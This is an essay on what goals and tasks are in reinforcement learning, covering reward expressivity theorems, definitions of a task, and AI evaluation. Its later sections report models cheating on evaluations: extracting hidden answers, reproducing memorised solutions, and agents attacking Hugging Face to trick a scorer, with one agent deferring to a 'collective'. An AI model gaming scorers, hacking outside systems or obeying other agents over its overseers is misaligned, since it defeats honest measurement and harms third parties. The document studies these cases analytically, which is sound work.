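If the designers of a bicycle program with a potential-based bonus stop rewarding arrival but continue training, the program no longer gains anything overall by riding to the target, because the bonus does not favour any policy. If training is already over, the policy is fixed and the bicycle still rides to the same place.

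With Randløv and Alstrøm's first reward function, removing the reward for arrival would not change the reward for circling. The two researchers meant getting closer to be a means of arriving, but the program received reward for it whether or not it led to arrival. Anscombe's condition on purposes also implies that the program was not getting closer in order to arrive. Anyone who was would have to take "But if you ride in circles, you won't arrive" as an objection, but failing to arrive does not reduce the program's reward for circling.

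Learned behaviour can also persist in other ways after it stops serving its purpose. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) study agents that keep their skills in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal, such as an agent that skilfully avoids obstacles on its way to the wrong place. Researchers have also found a language model that tended to seek a key it did not need. These cases differ from the instrumental goals in arguments about AI risk, which an agent pursues because they serve its other goals.

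People also sometimes keep pursuing a means after giving up the end. John Stuart Mill observed that people first want money for what it buys but can come to want it for itself. Bratman's requirement concerns what is rational, so a man who keeps saving after deciding never to buy the house he was saving for is not a counterexample. Either he has come to want the savings for their own sake, or he has not noticed that he no longer has a reason to save.

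## A preference that no reward function expresses

A potential-based bonus changes the rewards but not how they rank policies. If a goal is treated as such a ranking, one can also start with a ranking and ask whether any reward function produces it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask this about a designer, Alice, and a learning program, Bob. Alice has a task in mind, and she can convey it to Bob only by choosing a reward function.

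Sutton and Barto say that the reward defines the task, but here Alice has a task before there are any rewards. Her task can be a set of acceptable policies, or an ordering of policies or of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. A goal state would not be enough, because it does not rank the ways of failing. On a grid that also contains a fire, an agent that walks into the fire and one that never leaves its starting square both fail to reach the goal square, but Alice may think the first failure much worse. When Bowling and colleagues discuss this work, they describe the orderings it calls tasks as an account of "goals and purposes".

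### Two corridors

Suppose a delivery robot alternates between two corridors, A and B, at every step, whatever action it takes. In each corridor it can keep to the left (action 0) or to the right (action 1). The people who use the corridors don't mind which side it chooses, as long as it is the same side in both. The acceptable policies are therefore 00 and 11, where the first digit is the action in A and the second is the action in B. The other two policies are 01 and 10.

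Let a(x) be the reward for action x in corridor A, and b(y) the reward for action y in corridor B. A robot that starts in A is there on every odd step and in B on every even one, so its return is

V(xy) = [a(x) + γb(y)](1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = [a(x) + γb(y)]/(1 − γ²)

Each value is the sum of a part for A and a part for B. It follows that

V(00) + V(11) = V(01) + V(10)

because a(0), a(1), b(0) and b(1) each appear once on both sides, with the same weights. If 00 and 11 were each better than both of the other policies, the left side would be larger than the right. So no reward function of this kind expresses what the people in the corridors want.

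For example, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for keeping left in either corridor, policy 00 has a return of 10, policy 01 about 5.3, policy 10 about 4.7 and policy 11 has 0. These rewards would suit someone who accepts every policy except 11 ("always 1"), as long as the acceptable policies don't have to be equally good. If Alice instead chooses rewards that make 00 and 11 tie for best, the other two policies tie with them.

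Abel and colleagues use the same example with the actions in one state relabelled, so that the acceptable policies are those that choose a different action in each state. They show that even with different transitions or a different discount factor, no reward function expresses this preference. They also give the example of a grid agent that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. In all these cases, the right action in one state depends on what the agent does in another, and a reward based only on the present step cannot create that dependence.

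They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. Under nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and sets of very dissimilar policies were the hardest to express. The corridor is therefore not an isolated case, although few designers would want a random set of policies. The original theorem is only that some finite environments contain an inexpressible set, although Abel and Ho later restate it as if they all did. An environment with a single state has none, because Alice can give a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest.

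### Rewarding the robot for repeating itself

Now suppose Alice gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot repeats its previous action, and 0 otherwise. Both acceptable policies earn 0 on the first step and 1 on every later step, so each has a return of γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 if γ is 0.9. The other two policies never repeat an action, so their return is 0. The proof no longer applies because the reward in B depends on what the robot did in A.

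Alice can turn this back into a Markov reward by adding the previous action to the state. This gives five states instead of two: the start, and each corridor combined with each previous action. Whether a reward can express her preference therefore depends on how much information the state contains. The reward hypothesis, as Sutton first stated it, does not limit what the reward may depend on, so its defenders can say that the corridors refute only the stronger claim that rewards are sufficient under any description of the states.

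In an appendix, Abel and colleagues explain that they assume Alice is given the states and actions. They also doubt that rewards based on the whole history are reasonable to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. If the robot had to remember its last ten actions, it would have about 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 states to learn about.

### Four axioms and a fifth

Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. They consider preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles among histories. They begin with the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The preferences of the traveller from the introduction, for whom a train journey has utility 10, a bus journey 6 and staying at home 0, satisfy all four.

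Completeness requires that, given any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If someone asks her to compare taking the bus with an even chance of taking the train or staying at home, she cannot answer that she has no view.

Transitivity requires that if she prefers the train to the bus and the bus to staying at home, she also prefers the train to staying at home.

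Independence requires that adding the same alternative to two options leaves her preference between them unchanged. Since she prefers the train to the bus, she must also prefer a coin toss between the train and home to a coin toss between the bus and home. The same must hold for any biased coin that could land either way.

Continuity requires that some chance of the train, with home as the alternative, be exactly as good for her as the bus for certain. Here that chance is 0.6, because 0.6 × 10 = 6.

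These axioms alone guarantee a reward of a sort. The designer can reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. If that utility goes from 0 to 2 to 5, the rewards are 2 and 3. But calculating such a reward may require a record of everything that has happened. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. They state it in terms of gambles, but it is easier to read in terms of utilities. Write t·A for a step t followed by the history A. Then for every step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

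u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same step t in front of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them, but always by the same factor, γ(t), whatever the histories are. If a coin toss decides which of two films someone will see, and one of the films starts with ten minutes of advertisements, then a γ(t) of 1 for the advertisements implies that she doesn't care which film has them, even if she likes one film much better.

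The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ, both depending only on the step, such that the utilities obey

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

and rank histories and gambles as the preferences do. Half of the proof is short. Give the empty history a utility of 0 and let r(t) be the utility of the step t on its own. If B is the empty history, the fifth axiom becomes u(t·A) − r(t) = γ(t)u(A), which is the equation above. Applying it to one step after another gives a discounted sum of rewards.

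The preference about the corridors breaks the fifth axiom. If the robot has kept left in A, Alice prefers that it keep left in B, and if it has kept right in A, she prefers right. The first step can therefore reverse her preference between the two continuations, which the axiom rules out because γ(t) is never negative. Someone who prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, also breaks the axiom, because a hundred days of waiting reverse her preference. Many people would call that irrational, but it is reasonable to want a robot to keep to one side. The fifth axiom is therefore more a limit on what the reward can take into account than a standard of rationality, and Alice can often satisfy it by adding information to the state.

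Abel and colleagues also describe a case where Alice prefers one policy to another although they differ only in a state the robot never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences before introducing their axioms, by assuming that preferences between policies follow from preferences between the histories the policies produce. Alice's two policies produce the same histories. The assumption seems harmless for a robot, but a woman may want to be someone who would hand in a lost wallet, even if she never finds one, and under this assumption her wish is not a goal.

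Bowling and colleagues write that their result neither simply affirms nor refutes the reward hypothesis. The result shifts the question from whether rewards can express every goal to whether every goal is a preference that satisfies the five axioms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that they have "axiomatically settled" the hypothesis, but argues that it was never designed for evolution. According to the paper, a bacterium's instrumental goals within its lifetime, such as regulating its temperature, serve a final goal that operates across generations.

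### Objections to the axioms

Completeness has many critics. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that things are comparable only in some respect. A stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it cannot simply be greater. If the same is true of happiness and justice, someone who cares about both may have no ranking of some outcomes.

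A choice need not reveal a preference, though *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that the usual defence of assuming people can rank any two options is that they do choose in the end. Suppose a woman has offers to work as a nurse and as a carpenter and cannot say which is better. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year for nursing would decide the matter. If she is just as undecided after the raise, she was not indifferent, and she had no preference either. A reward function would give each job a number and so rank the two jobs, although she has no such ranking.

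Giving up completeness creates another problem. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* introduces a condition that is hard to reject. If someone prefers one gamble to another, she must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The paper proves that this condition conflicts with independence if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. It recommends keeping the condition and giving up independence.

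Independence has been controversial since the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in 1953. Many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. The second choice is the same as the first except that both options have an 89% chance of nothing in place of an 89% chance of £1 million, so holding both preferences violates independence. Bowling and colleagues answer such evidence by distinguishing people's goals from their behaviour in pursuing them. This is a good reply if people regard their choices as mistakes, but Allais thought the choices were reasonable.

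Designers can also have preferences that violate independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants to maximise its earnings per trip while using at most 5 units of energy on average. Option A earns £10 and uses 5 units. Option B earns £30 but uses 6, which exceeds the limit, so the firm prefers A. Option C earns nothing and uses 4. An even mixture of A and C earns £5 on average, while an even mixture of B and C earns £15 and uses exactly 5 units, so the firm prefers the mixture with B. Bowling and colleagues give a more abstract example and conclude that such constrained objectives do not always fit their notion of goals. They also suggest that an agent's choice now should not depend on what might have happened but didn't, whereas the firm's preference between A and B depends on the chance that C would have come up instead. Still, a firm could reasonably want to limit its average energy use.

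When a designer cares about risk, adding information to the state can let a reward function pick out her best policy without reproducing her full ranking. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The designer scores policies by the average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, which scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, which scores 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute a case like this to the fifth axiom and point out that adding information to the state solves it. Once the state includes the first reward, a reward function can indeed pick out the best policy. But the designer's scoring rule also violates independence. She prefers a certain total of 1 to an even chance of 1 or 2, yet if each is mixed equally with a certain 2, the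 scores become 0.75 and about 1.19. Her preference reverses, so no expected sum of rewards can reproduce her ranking, however much information the state includes.

Continuity fails if some outcome is so bad that no chance of it is acceptable. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study an agent that prefers any safe gamble to any gamble with even a tiny chance of disaster, so there is no break-even point. They build on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that, without continuity, a list of numbers can replace the single utility. The agent compares two lists one number at a time, moving to the next only if there is a tie. Their agent needs only two numbers, one for safety and one for everything else.

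A taxi that gave safety strict priority would make any detour, however long, to reduce the risk of an accident by one in a billion. If a designer instead uses a single reward with a penalty of a million for an accident, the taxi will accept a one-in-a-million risk for a gain of 1. People who drive to a restaurant accept some risk of death for a small benefit, so most of them seem to have a break-even point, though it is less clear that they would want a machine to have one.

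Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton claimed in 2021 that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. The reply *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes this. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find that a single Markov reward cannot express most problems that involve several objectives or sensitivity to risk. It also cannot express most "modal" problems, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does, such as requiring that the agent always be able to return to its starting point.

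Several reward functions together can express preferences that a single one cannot. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) proves that, apart from degenerate cases, any given set of deterministic policies can be picked out by some set of reward functions. Two are enough for the corridors. The first gives 1 for keeping left in A and −1/γ for keeping left in B, and the second gives the same amounts with the signs reversed. Both acceptable policies have a return of 0 under each reward function, while 01 and 10 each have a negative return under one of them. Alice can therefore pick out the acceptable policies by requiring that neither return be negative. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra expressive power always comes from breaking at least one axiom.

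### Rewards as syntax, preferences as meaning

These results compare rewards with the preferences they express. Abel and Ho describe this comparison in general terms by proposing that rewards are the syntax of a goal and preferences are its meaning. The grid designer's rewards express the same preference before and after she multiplies them by ten, just as "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" describe the same event in different forms. On Abel and Ho's account, single rewards are like words, and values are like sentences, built by adding rewards over time and averaging over what might happen. The discount factor γ is part of the rules for combining rewards into values, so the grid agent's rewards did not determine what it pursued until someone fixed γ.

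One can then ask what any given way of writing down goals can express. Abel and Ho list several such "goal languages" and compare them with Markov reward. The table gives some of their assessments.

| Goal language | What the designer specifies | Expressive power, according to Abel and Ho |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | A number for each step | The standard of comparison |
| First-order logic | A condition on states | Same as Markov reward |
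| Average reward | A number for each step, averaged over the long run | Greater |
| Constrained | A reward to maximise within limits on others | Greater |
| Lexicographic | Several rewards in strict order of priority | Greater |
| Temporal logic | A condition on the whole course of events | Greater, including timing |
| Reward programs | A program that scores the record of behaviour | Greater, including timing and composition |

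*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that Markov reward can express some orderings of policies that average reward cannot. For instance, a single reward of 1 at the start adds nothing to an average over an endless future. If neither the policies nor the environment involve chance, a temporal logic formula is either true or false of each policy, so it can separate good policies from bad ones but cannot rank three policies as best, middling and worst, as Markov reward can. The paper also finds orderings that temporal logic can express and Markov reward cannot, so neither temporal logic nor Markov reward is more expressive overall.

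Abel and Ho leave open which axioms goals should satisfy. Bowling and colleagues assumed that policies are ranked by the histories they eventually produce and that rewards combine into an expected sum, but other choices are possible for both. A researcher could start with how people combine goals, such as running a marathon and avoiding injury, and ask what that implies about the preferences the goals express. Another option is to start with the preferences and ask which representation is shortest or easiest to compute with.

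Abel and Ho speculate that any account of goals that relates to experience can be expressed as some kind of preference relation. Two years earlier, in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and colleagues had called preferences "just another language for characterizing goals". The two statements are hard to reconcile. If preferences are only another language for describing goals, their own meaning still has to be explained, and the later paper does not explain it. But if having a goal means having certain preferences, then a goal that violates completeness or independence is a reason to change the axioms, not to stop describing goals as preferences.

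### Ranking outcomes and having an end

A ranking of complete histories can show that two people have different purposes even when they move in the same way, because it also ranks histories that never happen. Anscombe's man at the pump wants to poison the people in the house, so he ranks histories in which he pumps and they die above those in which he pumps and nobody dies. A man who pumps only for his wages, and has no interest in the people in the house, is indifferent between these histories.

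Larry's trip to the barber is a harder case. He wanted a haircut and a cream soda, and the barber could provide both. Suppose he ranks getting both highest, then the haircut alone, then the soda alone, then neither. He went for the haircut, but the same ranking also fits his going for the soda. On Davidson's account, the difference is which desire caused the trip, and a ranking of histories does not include that.

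Ruth can decide to visit her brother without changing how she ranks the visit against a day in bed. One could record the decision as a new preference for the visit, but a preference can remain one consideration among others, whereas for Bratman an intention settles the matter unless something makes her reconsider. The difference is greatest when she cannot rank her options at all. She can still choose one and make plans, but completeness excludes this case because it assumes she can always rank them.

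Having an end also requires much less than a complete ranking. A man who intends to learn Welsh needs some idea of what would count as success and must take steps towards it, but he may have no view about which is better in most pairs of possible lives where he succeeds.

Abel and Ho start from a notion of goals closer to the philosophers' than their formal account suggests. They describe goals as mental states that control rational behaviour, and distinguish them from desires, which may never affect what someone does, and from habits, which may not be rational. The preference is only the content of such a state. Their comparison with language helps to show what the preference leaves out. One person can assert that the door is shut while another hopes that it is, and the content is the same. Likewise, two people can rank all histories in the same way, though only one of them has made it her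 aim to bring about the best.

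## AI evaluations where the scored task differs from the set task

Alice had a task in mind for the corridor robot, but no reward based on the current step could express it. People who evaluate AI agents have a related problem, because they describe a task in words but score it with a program, which may reward something else. How to describe this mismatch depends on the definition of "task", and machine learning researchers use several.

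### Definitions of a task

Abel and Ho say that reinforcement learning researchers most often characterise a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses "MDP" and "RL task" as synonyms. On this definition, moving a desk into the delivery robot's way gives the robot a new task, just as putting a wall across the grid gave the grid agent a new task.

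White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, separates the environment from what an agent should do in it. For her, the environment consists only of states, actions and transition probabilities. A task is a further list of four things,

(𝒫, r, γ, i)

where 𝒫 is the set of policies under consideration, r is the reward function, γ is the discount, and i is the "interest", which records how much the user cares about performance from each state. If one robot has to go to the kitchen and another to the conference room, they have different tasks in the same environment. So do the two grid agents with γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.8.

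White also lets γ vary between moves, so that a designer can decide where a task ends without changing the environment. Suppose a robot moves along a row of three squares, and moving right from the last square returns it to the first. If γ is 0 for that move, nothing after it counts, and each trip along the row is a separate episode. If γ is 0.99 for every move, the trips form one task that never ends. White shows that one can rewrite any option as a task in the same way. For the delivery robot's option of leaving the office, γ is 1 minus the probability of stopping, and the interest is 1 in the office and 0 elsewhere.

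In one of White's simulations, a taxi has to collect a passenger and take her to her destination. Most steps carry a penalty of 1, and turns add a little more, especially with the passenger aboard. With γ = 0.1 for the pickup and 0.99 for every other move, the taxi takes the best route, with a total penalty of 7.7. With γ = 0 for the pickup, it ignores the turns it will have to make later, and the total penalty is 8. If γ is 0 whenever the taxi is at the pickup point with the passenger aboard, it stays near that point and never delivers her. By White's definition, these are three different tasks, although she describes the taxi's goal throughout as taking the passenger to her destination.

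Researchers in transfer learning, where a program reuses what it learned on one problem to solve another, use a narrower definition of a task. Pan and Yang, in *A Survey on Transfer Learning*, divide a problem into a domain and a task. The domain is the set of possible inputs and their probabilities. The task is a set of labels and a function that gives the label for each input. The program has to learn this function from examples. A program that sorts documents has a new task if it has to use ten labels instead of two, but only a new domain if the documents are in a different language and the labels mean the same.

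In meta-learning, researchers train a program on many problems so that it can learn a new one quickly. They treat each task as a random draw from a distribution of problems. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) defines a task by its inputs, outputs, length, transition probabilities and loss function (a measure of error). Hoppmann and Scholz count telling cats from dogs as one task and telling cats from horses as another from the same distribution. They also call classifying animals in general a "meta-task", so the same work can be one task or many, depending on the level of description.

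Authors in this field also disagree about what can vary between draws. In *Meta Learning MDPs with Linear Transition Models* (2022), the tasks have the same states, actions and rewards and differ only in their transition probabilities. White's list could be identical for all of them. *Meta-Learning and representation learner* (2024) uses Baxter's formalism, in which a probability distribution over the data defines the task.

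A task for evaluating an AI agent, such as a program that writes and runs code, usually consists of instructions, an environment and a scoring rule. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a typical case, in which the agent receives a codebase and a description of a problem with it, and has to change the code to solve the problem. Hidden tests determine whether it succeeded.

### Counting the tasks in a mailroom

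Suppose a program sorts a firm's letters into trays for orders, invoices and complaints. It receives a reward of 1 for each letter in the right tray and 0 for each mistake. One of four things then changes. In the first case, the same kinds of letters arrive in December, but more of them are orders. In the second, the firm decides that losing a complaint is serious and sets the reward for putting one in the wrong tray to −10. In the third, the firm decides that large orders should go in the invoice tray. In the fourth, a manager rewrites the instructions more clearly and changes nothing else. The table shows whether the program has a new task in each case under each definition, taken literally.

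| Definition of a task | More orders | Larger penalty | New rule for trays | Clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDP, or the similar list in Hoppmann and Scholz | New | New | New | Same |
| White: policies, reward, discount, interest | Same | New | New | Same |
| Pan and Yang: labels and a function | Same | Same | New | Same |
| Baxter: a distribution over the data | New | Same | New | Same |
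| Agent evaluation: instructions, environment, scoring rule | New | New | New | New |

The definitions agree only about the new rule for trays, which changes the right answers. They differ on the other changes because each field holds different things fixed. Pan and Yang want to be able to say that a program does the same task on unfamiliar inputs, so they leave the frequency of inputs out of their definition of a task. Someone who reads that a program "generalises to new tasks" therefore needs to know which definition the researchers used, because the program might have learned a new set of trays or might only have handled December's inputs.

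### Treating and healing

Philosophers also use "task" as a technical term for a kind of verb. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished task verbs, such as "treat", "hunt" and "look", from achievement verbs, such as "heal", "find" and "see". A doctor can treat a patient unsuccessfully, but she has healed him only if he also gets well. Healing is not a second activity alongside the treatment.

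A task in Ryle's sense is something a person does, whether or not it succeeds, whereas the machine learning definitions describe a task as the problem to be solved. Evaluators who report that a model "completed" a task are using an achievement verb.

A scoring rule usually checks for the result. Suppose a hospital gives its doctors a point for every patient who is well a month after treatment. A doctor earns the point whether her treatment cured the patient, he recovered on his own, or he was never ill. She healed him only in the first case, because healing him means causing his recovery. Davidson raised a similar problem about causes with his example of the climber.

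How a result comes about matters for some tasks but not for others. Ryle pointed out that people sometimes find things without looking for them, and someone who asks a friend to find her keys will be just as pleased if he comes across them by accident. But if a teacher asks a pupil to find the square root of 1,764 by hand, a pupil who reads 42 off a calculator has not done what she asked. An evaluator has to decide which case a task resembles, then write instructions and a scoring rule that both reflect that decision.

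### Tests that reject correct solutions

In SWE-bench, a set of programming problems first released in 2023, the scoring can differ from the instructions even when a model does nothing wrong. Each problem comes from a real correction to open-source software. The model receives the original description of the problem and the code as it was before the correction. Its solution must pass all the hidden tests, which check that the problem is gone and that the rest of the code still works. Many of the original problems had unclear descriptions or unfair tests, so in 2024 experts reviewed 1,699 of them for OpenAI, which kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

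OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults remained in the benchmark. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The audit concentrated on problems that models often failed, so this rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, but those 82 problems alone make up about 16% of it.

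In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details the instructions did not mention. One problem concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The instructions are to make it read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a function expects. The tests also load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the instructions. A programmer could make the tool read type hints perfectly and still fail the tests because she chose a different name.

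Another 18.8% had tests that checked more than the instructions described. For example, the original fix to a function in a mathematics library corrected three faults, and the tests check all three, but the instructions describe only one. Models often fixed that fault and then failed the tests for the other two. In both examples, the model did the set task but failed the scored task.

A model can also do well on the scored task because its training data included the software. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter named "edit_only", which the instructions do not explicitly request. The model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had such a parameter. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or details of the problem descriptions.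 It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set.

Later the same year, OpenAI audited that set too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review done mainly by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of the 731 public problems broken, while experienced engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, someone who had separately audited the whole set estimated that 15 to 24% of the problems were unsolvable. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI also counted problems whose tests were too easy to pass. The engineers found that 9.4% of the problems had tests that miss part of what the instructions ask for, so an incomplete solution can pass.

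Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on these problems. If 30% of the problems are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, because only 70% are sound. Incomplete solutions or copying may explain some of these passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

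OpenAI traces many of the faults to the origin of the tests. Programmers wrote them to check a particular change, often after long discussions with colleagues, not to define what counts as solving the problem. An evaluator can fix this by writing the instructions and tests together, but both may still miss what the user wants. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines a tool that proves inequalities. It produces a correct proof that a checker accepts, but the statement it proves is weaker than the one the mathematician needed.

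### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability with its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it is not how long the model can keep running. For example, if a model succeeds on nine out of ten one-hour tasks, half of the four-hour tasks and one in ten of the sixteen-hour tasks, its time horizon is four hours, even if it finishes each task in minutes.

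In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It detected cheating more often than it had with any other public model tested using the same set-up. METR defines cheating as improving one's score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

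METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The upper end of the interval for the 71-hour estimate is more than five years of full-time work.

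The way evaluators score cheating can change a model's measured time horizon even when its behaviour is the same. Suppose a model attempts ten eight-hour tasks. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 3 out of 10, and its time horizon is probably below eight hours. If the cheating attempts are excluded, the rate is 3 out of 6, which puts the time horizon at eight hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 7 out of 10, and the time horizon is longer than eight hours.

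Counting cheating as failure assumes that the rules are part of the task, as they are in chess, where a checkmate reached by cheating is not a win. This is the right choice for judging whether the model did what it was asked. But METR wanted to know what the model is capable of, and a model that cheats on a problem might also have been able to solve it honestly. The 11.3-hour figure may therefore understate the model's capability.

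Discarding the attempts treats them as providing no information about the set task. The resulting estimate is fair only if the model would have solved the discarded tasks about as often as tasks of similar length that it attempted without cheating. The estimate will be too high if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, because most of the discarded attempts would have been failures, but the bias may be small if it cheats whenever it finds a loophole. Discarding the attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

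Counting cheating as success treats the task as getting the scorer to accept a submission, but the lengths then no longer fit the tasks. A problem that takes people twenty hours to solve might take only twenty minutes for someone allowed to read the expected answer. A model that passes by extracting the answer has completed the twenty-minute task but receives credit for the twenty-hour one. The 270 hours are therefore not a good measure of either the set task or the scored task.

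METR considers none of the three figures robust. Its tasks are also mostly too short for the higher estimates to mean much. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks are sixteen hours or longer. METR believes the model is not far ahead of the best existing ones, based on other benchmark scores and the general trend. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, though METR writes that it changed no conclusions as a result.

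METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Clearer wording has no effect on the mailroom program, which never reads its instructions, but a sentence that forbids looking for the hidden tests could change a language model's score on an otherwise identical problem. This is a good reason to count the instructions as part of the task in such evaluations.

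### What the agent is trying to do

An agent's goal can also differ from both the set task and the scored task. Suppose one agent is trying to fix three faults described in its instructions, while another is trying to pass the tests. If the tests cover all three faults, both agents may submit the same code, and their scores will not distinguish them. If the tests cover only one fault and both agents find this out, only the first still has a reason to fix the other two, so incomplete tests can reveal more about an agent's goal than complete ones.

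In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), some of the problems were impossible, and the agents were looking for ways to trick the scorer into accepting false solutions.

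The set task was to solve the problems, and the scored task was to submit something the scorer would accept. Understanding the scorer, which was neither task, earned no points by itself but could help the agents earn them later. If one asks Anscombe's question "Why?" about the attack, the first answer is "to learn how the scorer works" and the next is probably "to get our solutions accepted".

Levine instead writes that hundreds of the agents adopted the goal of hacking the site, and that another AI agent, not a human, supplied this goal. Both descriptions can be true if hacking the site was a means to understanding the scorer. They would lead to different predictions if the agents had learned how the scorer worked in some other way, because only agents that had come to treat hacking the site as a final goal would still have had a reason to continue the attack.

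The agents seem to have had goals besides their own scores. Mother Jones reports that one agent wrote "We should obey collective" and, after trying to delay, apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail individually. It may have been trying to help the group succeed or just to do what the others told it, and a scoring rule that gives each agent points for its own solutions rewards neither.

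The evidence about the agents' motives has limits. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the records. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have. They also relied on what the agents wrote while reasoning, but an agent's written reasons explain what it did only if they played a part in causing it. Larry, for example, could have truthfully said that he wanted a cream soda when he went to the barber, but he did not go for that reason.

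## Bratman's player who aims at two targets and intends neither

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack struggled to work out what the agents were trying to do. But even when it is clear what someone is trying to do, philosophers can disagree about whether she intends to do it. Bratman showed this in 1984 with a series of examples about video games.

A player has to guide a missile into a target. She is skilled, but the game is difficult and she doubts she will succeed. She tries anyway and hits the target in just the way she was trying to. It seems clear that she hits it intentionally, and a natural explanation is that she intended to. The general principle, which Bratman calls the Simple View, is that a person does something intentionally only if she intends to do it. She must have the intention while she acts, but she need not have formed it beforehand.

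Now suppose she is ambidextrous and plays two such games at once, one with each hand. She tries equally hard at both, hits target 1 and misses target 2. According to the Simple View, she intended to hit target 1. Her attitude to target 2 was the same, so she must have intended to hit that as well. Her miss is consistent with the Simple View, because people often fail to do what they intend.

Finally, suppose the two machines are linked. There is a reward for hitting either target, but if she is about to hit both at once, the machines shut down. She knows she cannot hit both. Since each target is hard to hit, she decides that a second chance is worth the risk of a shutdown, and she plays both games. Again she hits target 1 through skill and seems to hit it intentionally. If the Simple View is true, she intended to hit each target, though she knew she could not hit both.

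### Why intentions should be consistent

Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans, and a plan that someone cannot carry out in full is a poor guide, so he thinks a person's intentions should fit together. He calls them weakly consistent if they form a plan that does not contradict itself, and strongly consistent if the person could carry out the whole plan in a world where her beliefs are true. For example, a woman who intends to have lunch in Leeds today and to have lunch with Tom today has weakly consistent intentions. If she eats lunch only once a day and believes that Tom is in London until the evening, her intentions are not strongly consistent.

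Bratman holds that rational intentions should be strongly consistent, other things being equal. Desires need not be, so Ruth could reasonably want both to visit her brother and to spend the day in bed.

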